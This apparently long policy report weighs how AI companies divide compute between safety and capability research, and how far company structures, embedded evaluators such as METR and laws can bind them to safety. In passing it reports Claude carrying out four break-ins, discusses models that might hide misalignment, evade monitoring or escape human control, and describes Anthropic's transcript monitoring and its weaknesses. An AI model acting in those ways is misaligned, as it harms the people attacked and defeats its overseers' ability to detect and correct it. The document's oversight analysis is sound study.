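The answer depends on whether customers can use the capability researchers' chips once that research is finished. If they can use all of them, customers' share of compute rises from 45 to 95 percent. They then lose a month of much better service for every month of delay, so they may be better off giving up some compute now to get the finished model on time. If the freed chips can't serve customers, perhaps because the company built them for training, customers lose much less from a delay.

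The next small amount of compute for safety research should come from customers if they will have more than 63.5 percent of compute after the period ends, and from capability research if they will have less.

Gan calculates this for a company that has already raised safety's share of compute to 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point to safety. Risk is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period, and services are measured in the model's own units.

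| Where the point comes from | Risk removed | Services lost | Risk removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips later | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety research removes 25 percent more risk than taking it from customers, because it also slows frontier development. This advantage would disappear if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, because the longer exposure to dangerous models would then outweigh the extra time for learning.

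The threshold also depends on how much of its compute a company already uses for capability research. When that share is large, losing one percentage point causes less delay. Above 64 percent, capability research should give up the compute even if customers could use every freed chip. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may be above this level. At most 38 percent of its compute spending was for paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 62 percent and 73 percent for everything else, but this includes free users and staff using Claude, so the research share could still be below 64 percent.

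Anthropic's customers have wanted more compute than it could supply. Gan infers from this that the company values using a chip for research more than the revenue it would earn by using the chip to serve customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A regulator who also cared about catastrophes would have less reason than Anthropic does to protect that research. This is the best argument for taking the compute from capability research instead of from customers, who already get less than they want.

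The result depends even more on how Gan values customers' service. Gan assumes that its value to customers grows with the square root of the amount they get, so four times the service is worth twice as much. If value grew with the fourth root instead, customers would feel a cut more sharply, and capability research should give up the compute in every case. If value grew with the three-quarters power, customers should give it up even if they could use none of the freed chips. Nobody knows which exponent is right, so real companies shouldn't treat 63.5 percent as a rule.

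### Why early safety research does more

In Gan's main comparison, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute, so no model is delayed.

| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% until capability is 30% of the way to the endpoint, then 5% | 52% |
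| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under all three plans that add safety compute. The early plans do better because knowledge gained at the start lowers the risk at every later stage, and three-quarters of the risk under the starting allocation comes in the second half of capability development. Early on, the company also has fewer chips and weaker models, so customers lose less when it moves a tenth of its compute to safety. Most of the benefit comes from changing safety's share of compute once, partway through, and a company could make one change much more easily than a dozen.

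The lost revenue could still be large. In the plan with a constant 14.8 percent, customers' share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, a cut of about 22 percent. If its revenue had fallen in proportion, Anthropic would have lost about $2.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Higher prices could make up some of the loss. Gan's model measures services, not money, so it doesn't show whether a company could afford the cut.

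With a sacrifice of this size, letting the regulator cut capability research as well as customers' services lowers the risk by less than one percentage point in the best plans, whether or not customers can use the freed chips. This makes more difference when the sacrifice is larger. If customers gave up 69 percent of their services, the best plan that took compute only from them would leave a 30 percent risk. Cutting capability research too would lower this to 21 percent if customers could use all the freed chips later, and to 14.5 percent if they could use none.

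### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75 percent risk and the effectiveness of safety research in reducing it are both assumptions based on the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan has therefore already assumed that safety research works well, so the fall to 51 percent isn't independent evidence that it does.

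Gan also tries a starting risk of 25 percent, which a pause would lower to 10 percent. The same sacrifice by customers reduces the risk to 14 percent, and the threshold stays at 63.5 percent. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree on where the compute should come from.

The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues after that, a constant plan with the same sacrifice leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

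Suppose a regulator has to fix the shares in advance, without knowing how well safety research will work. In the ten versions of the model where safety work has no effect on capability, the regulator's choice is never more than 0.15 percentage points worse than the best fixed shares Gan tested, but it can be almost 6 points worse when safety work also advances capability. Better models then arrive sooner, so customers lose less than the regulator expected, and the regulator could have given safety research a larger share.

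If customers can use all the freed chips, knowing in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate this loss, while knowing whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce it. So it is worthwhile for auditors to sort research projects carefully, even though many are hard to classify. But the faster progress offers no protection if safety research is also weak and its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models. In that version, the chance of catastrophe is 98 percent.

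Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline, but real competitors would respond to what the company did. The model also includes a regulator who can see and enforce the compute shares, and no company faces such a regulator today.

### Anthropic's pace in practice

METR, an independent assessor, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the earlier rate is from March 2024 to October 2025 and that the comparison covers well-specified tasks. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI.

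The estimate is very uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals'.

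METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. That supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down, though METR was unsure about this figure too.

Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of the reasoning, though the missing evidence might not have settled the question. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about what it meant.

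The redactions would be easier to accept if Anthropic's public statements had matched its private ones more closely. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but most readers would have assumed a figure well below 2.

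Gan's square-root rule gives a rough estimate of the cut needed to undo the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have to cut the compute for capability research to a quarter. Starting from 50 percent of all compute, that means 12.5 percent, a little below Dean and Larsen's 15 percent cap. If the pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, a cut to about 30 percent would be enough, while a factor of 3 would require a cut to less than 6 percent. Taking the compute for safety from customers instead would not slow the pace.

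## Can a company bind itself to put safety ahead of revenue?

A company can bind itself to put safety ahead of revenue only to a limited extent. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can halt a release, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. But none of the current arrangements would reliably stop managers from cutting safety research. Outsiders can rarely see such a cut, and almost nobody outside management can reverse it.

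### Why promises get harder to keep

Companies tend to make safety promises when keeping them costs little. Anthropic had few customers to lose when it promised to pause, and it dropped the promise when a pause could have cost billions of dollars. Anthropic had made the promise itself and was free to change it.

Suppose Anthropic's managers decided to halve its safety research, from 6 to 3 percent of research compute, without changing any of the tests it runs before a release. If research uses half of the company's compute, this would have freed about $84 million worth of compute in the second quarter of 2026. A company that cared only about money would keep a promise not to do this if

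q × P > C

where *C* is what it gains by breaking the promise, *P* is the penalty, and *q* is the chance that someone discovers the breach and imposes the penalty. With a gain of $84 million and a 10 percent chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $840 million. Damage to the company's reputation counts as part of the penalty, but only if people find out.

Part of Amodei's reply to critics is that Anthropic has accepted costs for safety without anyone forcing it to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger known as Zvi, reprints Amodei's answer to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Amodei's examples include strong safeguards against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The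 choices are good evidence of what Anthropic's current leaders want, but a binding commitment would have to hold even if those leaders or their successors wanted something else.

| Device | Who can enforce it? | Who can change it? | Has anyone tested it? | Would it stop the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety policy | The company | The company | Yes, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | No |
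| Public benefit status | Shareholders, in court | Shareholders, by a vote | Hardly | No |
| Anthropic's trust | The directors it elects | Shareholders, under special rules | No public case of it overruling managers | Only if its directors objected |
| Anthropic's founders' share | The founders | The founders | It is new | Not if the founders wanted the cut |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The committee, with two states watching | OpenAI, within terms it agreed with the states | No public case of it halting a release | Probably not |
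| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, but they can publish | The company | Yes, since autumn 2026 | No, but they might reveal it |
| State disclosure laws | State officials | Legislators, though companies write their own frameworks | Very little | No |

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a public purpose. This duty protects directors who choose safety, because shareholders can't easily sue them for that choice.

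The same law does little to force that choice. Customers and the general public can't sue over the balance, but shareholders of a listed company can if they together hold at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law protects directors who made an informed decision, had no personal interest in it, and reached a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. Directors who moved 3 percent of research compute to a new model and wrote down their reasons would almost certainly meet that standard.

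A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had done so in May 2024 without announcing it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a further check. Anthropic says the trustees are independent of its managers and investors, own no equity and don't share in its profits. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that the trust elects a majority of the board under the company's October 2026 stock-market filing.

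A board can refuse to release a model, change a research budget or replace the chief executive. The trust can influence these decisions only through the directors it elects. In the example, the trustees would first have to hear about the cut. If their directors accepted it, the trustees would have to find new directors who would reverse it. Replacing directors is a drastic response to a change of three percentage points, so the trustees would probably do it only if the cut was part of a pattern.

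Seven co-founders control almost everything else that shareholders vote on. Fortune reports that their holding company owns a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing this control. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

The founders' share protects Anthropic from investors who want it to spend less on safety. A hostile fund could buy every other voting share and still be outvoted. But the founders' share doesn't protect the company from the founders themselves, some of whom run it, including Amodei, the chief executive. If managers wanted to cut safety spending, they and the shareholders who could object would partly be the same people.

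The trust's power has no end date, but it isn't permanent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of the company's charter before the October filing, describes two ways to amend the trust's terms. One required 85 percent of the voting power, a threshold raised from 75 percent in November 2025. The other required majorities of both the founders' and the preferred investors' shares. If the filing kept similar rules, ordinary shareholders could not weaken the trust alone, but the founders and large investors might be able to do it together.

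### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit that controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26 percent of the operating company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced her conditions for not opposing the deal, and California's attorney general reached a similar agreement with OpenAI.

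Under these terms, the operating company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can demand extra safeguards and halt a model release that OpenAI's rules would otherwise allow.

This gives the committee more power over releases than Anthropic's trust has, because the committee doesn't need to replace anyone first. The committee apparently hasn't had to use this power. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited its own researchers' concerns. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the foundation's board but not the operating company's. Nearly all the other directors sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also gets richer when OpenAI's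 shares rise.

The committee has much less power over research that isn't tied to a release. If managers halved a team studying how models five years from now might deceive people, the committee would have no launch to halt. It could argue that the cut was a safety question, so the directors had to ignore profits when deciding it. Managers could answer that the research wasn't working, and the directors would have to decide who was right.

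OpenAI's history is the closest thing to a test of whether a company can bind itself in this way. A nonprofit board had full legal control of the company, and at first one of the Superalignment team's leaders sat on it, yet managers still refused the team's requests for compute. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, a staff rebellion brought him back, which showed that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board much less power if most of the employees would leave with him.

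### Outsiders with staff passes

An embedded evaluator can tell the public when a company cuts its research budget, but can't reverse the cut. In October 2026, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company wants outsiders to study the private evidence and publish their conclusions.

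*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) points out that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. The company can require METR to remove confidential information, but METR can then disclose that it did so and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

These terms are better than METR's previous ones. In September, METR (2026) published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic edit the text.

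| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but removed nothing |
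| Study of research speed, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact it, and removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic removed the most material when its formal power to do so was weakest, but by then METR had also seen much more that rivals would want. These removals are still a problem, because Anthropic names compute as one of the subjects it considers commercially sensitive. If a report said that safety research had lost half its chips, the company might be able to remove that detail, and readers would know only that something was missing.

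Access to a company's internal records can still change what the company does before anyone publishes findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three break-ins by Claude that the company had already found. In August, while gathering test transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that their first search had missed, which contained the new case. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

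Publishing findings about a company also puts pressure on it. After METR's November study, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's pace with its chief executive's calls to slow down. A cut in safety research would draw similar coverage if METR could report it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has too few staff, and it has disclosed that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. Its authority also depends on Anthropic's permission. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but the fourth incident suggests that "no" is too strong an answer, because Anthropic might not have found that incident without METR.

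In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" safety at all. Accountants can audit a company because they have settled rules for measuring profit, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An evaluator's conclusion therefore rests heavily on judgment. If the company has removed the evidence, other researchers can't argue with that judgment or learn from it.

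OpenAI has had outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November 2026 it went further by naming four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Goodfire is an odd choice for an independent check because OpenAI had considered buying it a few months earlier and Anthropic is one of its investors.

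Google and Meta have also allowed some outside scrutiny. Both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot that METR began in February 2026 on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results, and each company approved what private information METR could disclose.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The October review shows how much an outside assessor can learn from a company's own account. In its August risk report, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment "low", up from "very low". Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it raised the rating because of the recent break-ins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

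Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several claims, including that the models probably couldn't do much harm without anyone noticing, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch harmful behavior.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, though this was their best guess. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

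The reason matters because the models' capabilities won't stay limited. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 20 percent chance of being misaligned enough to try, and a 50 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the three as independent.) The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 percent. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk rises to 5 percent. Safety research would then have to reduce the product of those two probabilities fiftyfold to bring the risk back to 0.1 percent. Halving that research while the models improve would therefore be dangerous even if the company's current rating were reassuring.

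The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before METR had staff-like access, so they couldn't compare the company's description of its monitoring with the monitoring itself. That report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made the reviewers think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on another part of an earlier report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

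By November, METR had much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish that opinion, but it could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed or spend more on safety research.

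### What the law requires

California's SB 53 gives some company promises legal force. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York also requires safety frameworks and reports on new models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

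SB 53 doesn't set a minimum for safety research, so the cut in the example would break the law only if the company had ruled it out in its framework. Even then, the company could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

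Companies also decide which promises go into the legally required document. Calvin complains that Anthropic supplemented its better-known safety policy with a separate, weaker compliance framework, which has no binding rules for models used only inside the company. Amodei defends this as necessary for flexibility. If a company stated in its framework how it divides its compute, as Dean and Larsen suggest, managers who wanted to cut safety research would at least have to explain themselves in public.

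Three federal proposals pending in early December 2026 would all affect decisions about releasing models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Effect on releases | Effect on research priorities |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Little |
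| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Advanced models would need approval before release | Indirect, since a company would need research good enough to win approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could block a dangerous model, and developers would be liable for unintended harm to third parties | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the research budget. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies, which couldn't send them away as they could METR. But the Act would limit capabilities without setting a minimum for safety research, so a company could use the chips freed by the limit to serve customers. Liability would make safety research more valuable by making accidents more expensive, though mostly for harms that a court could trace to a particular model. Most of the draft's measures would take effect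 after 18 months.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Such fines would change the calculation at the start of this section. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue was about $46 billion a year, so a hypothetical 2 percent fine would be about $930 million. With a 10 percent chance of punishment, the expected fine would be about $93 million, slightly more than a gain of $84 million. The fine would still have to apply to research promises, but Anthropic's proposal mainly covers testing, disclosure, security and releases. Calvin also objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model.

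Giving money away is harder to undo than any of these arrangements. Anthropic recently contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its managers can't easily take that back if revenue falls. A company could do the same for safety research by paying a university or nonprofit in advance for ten years of fundamental work. That work could then continue even if managers cut the company's own safety team. But researchers who needed a frontier model would still depend on the company for access.
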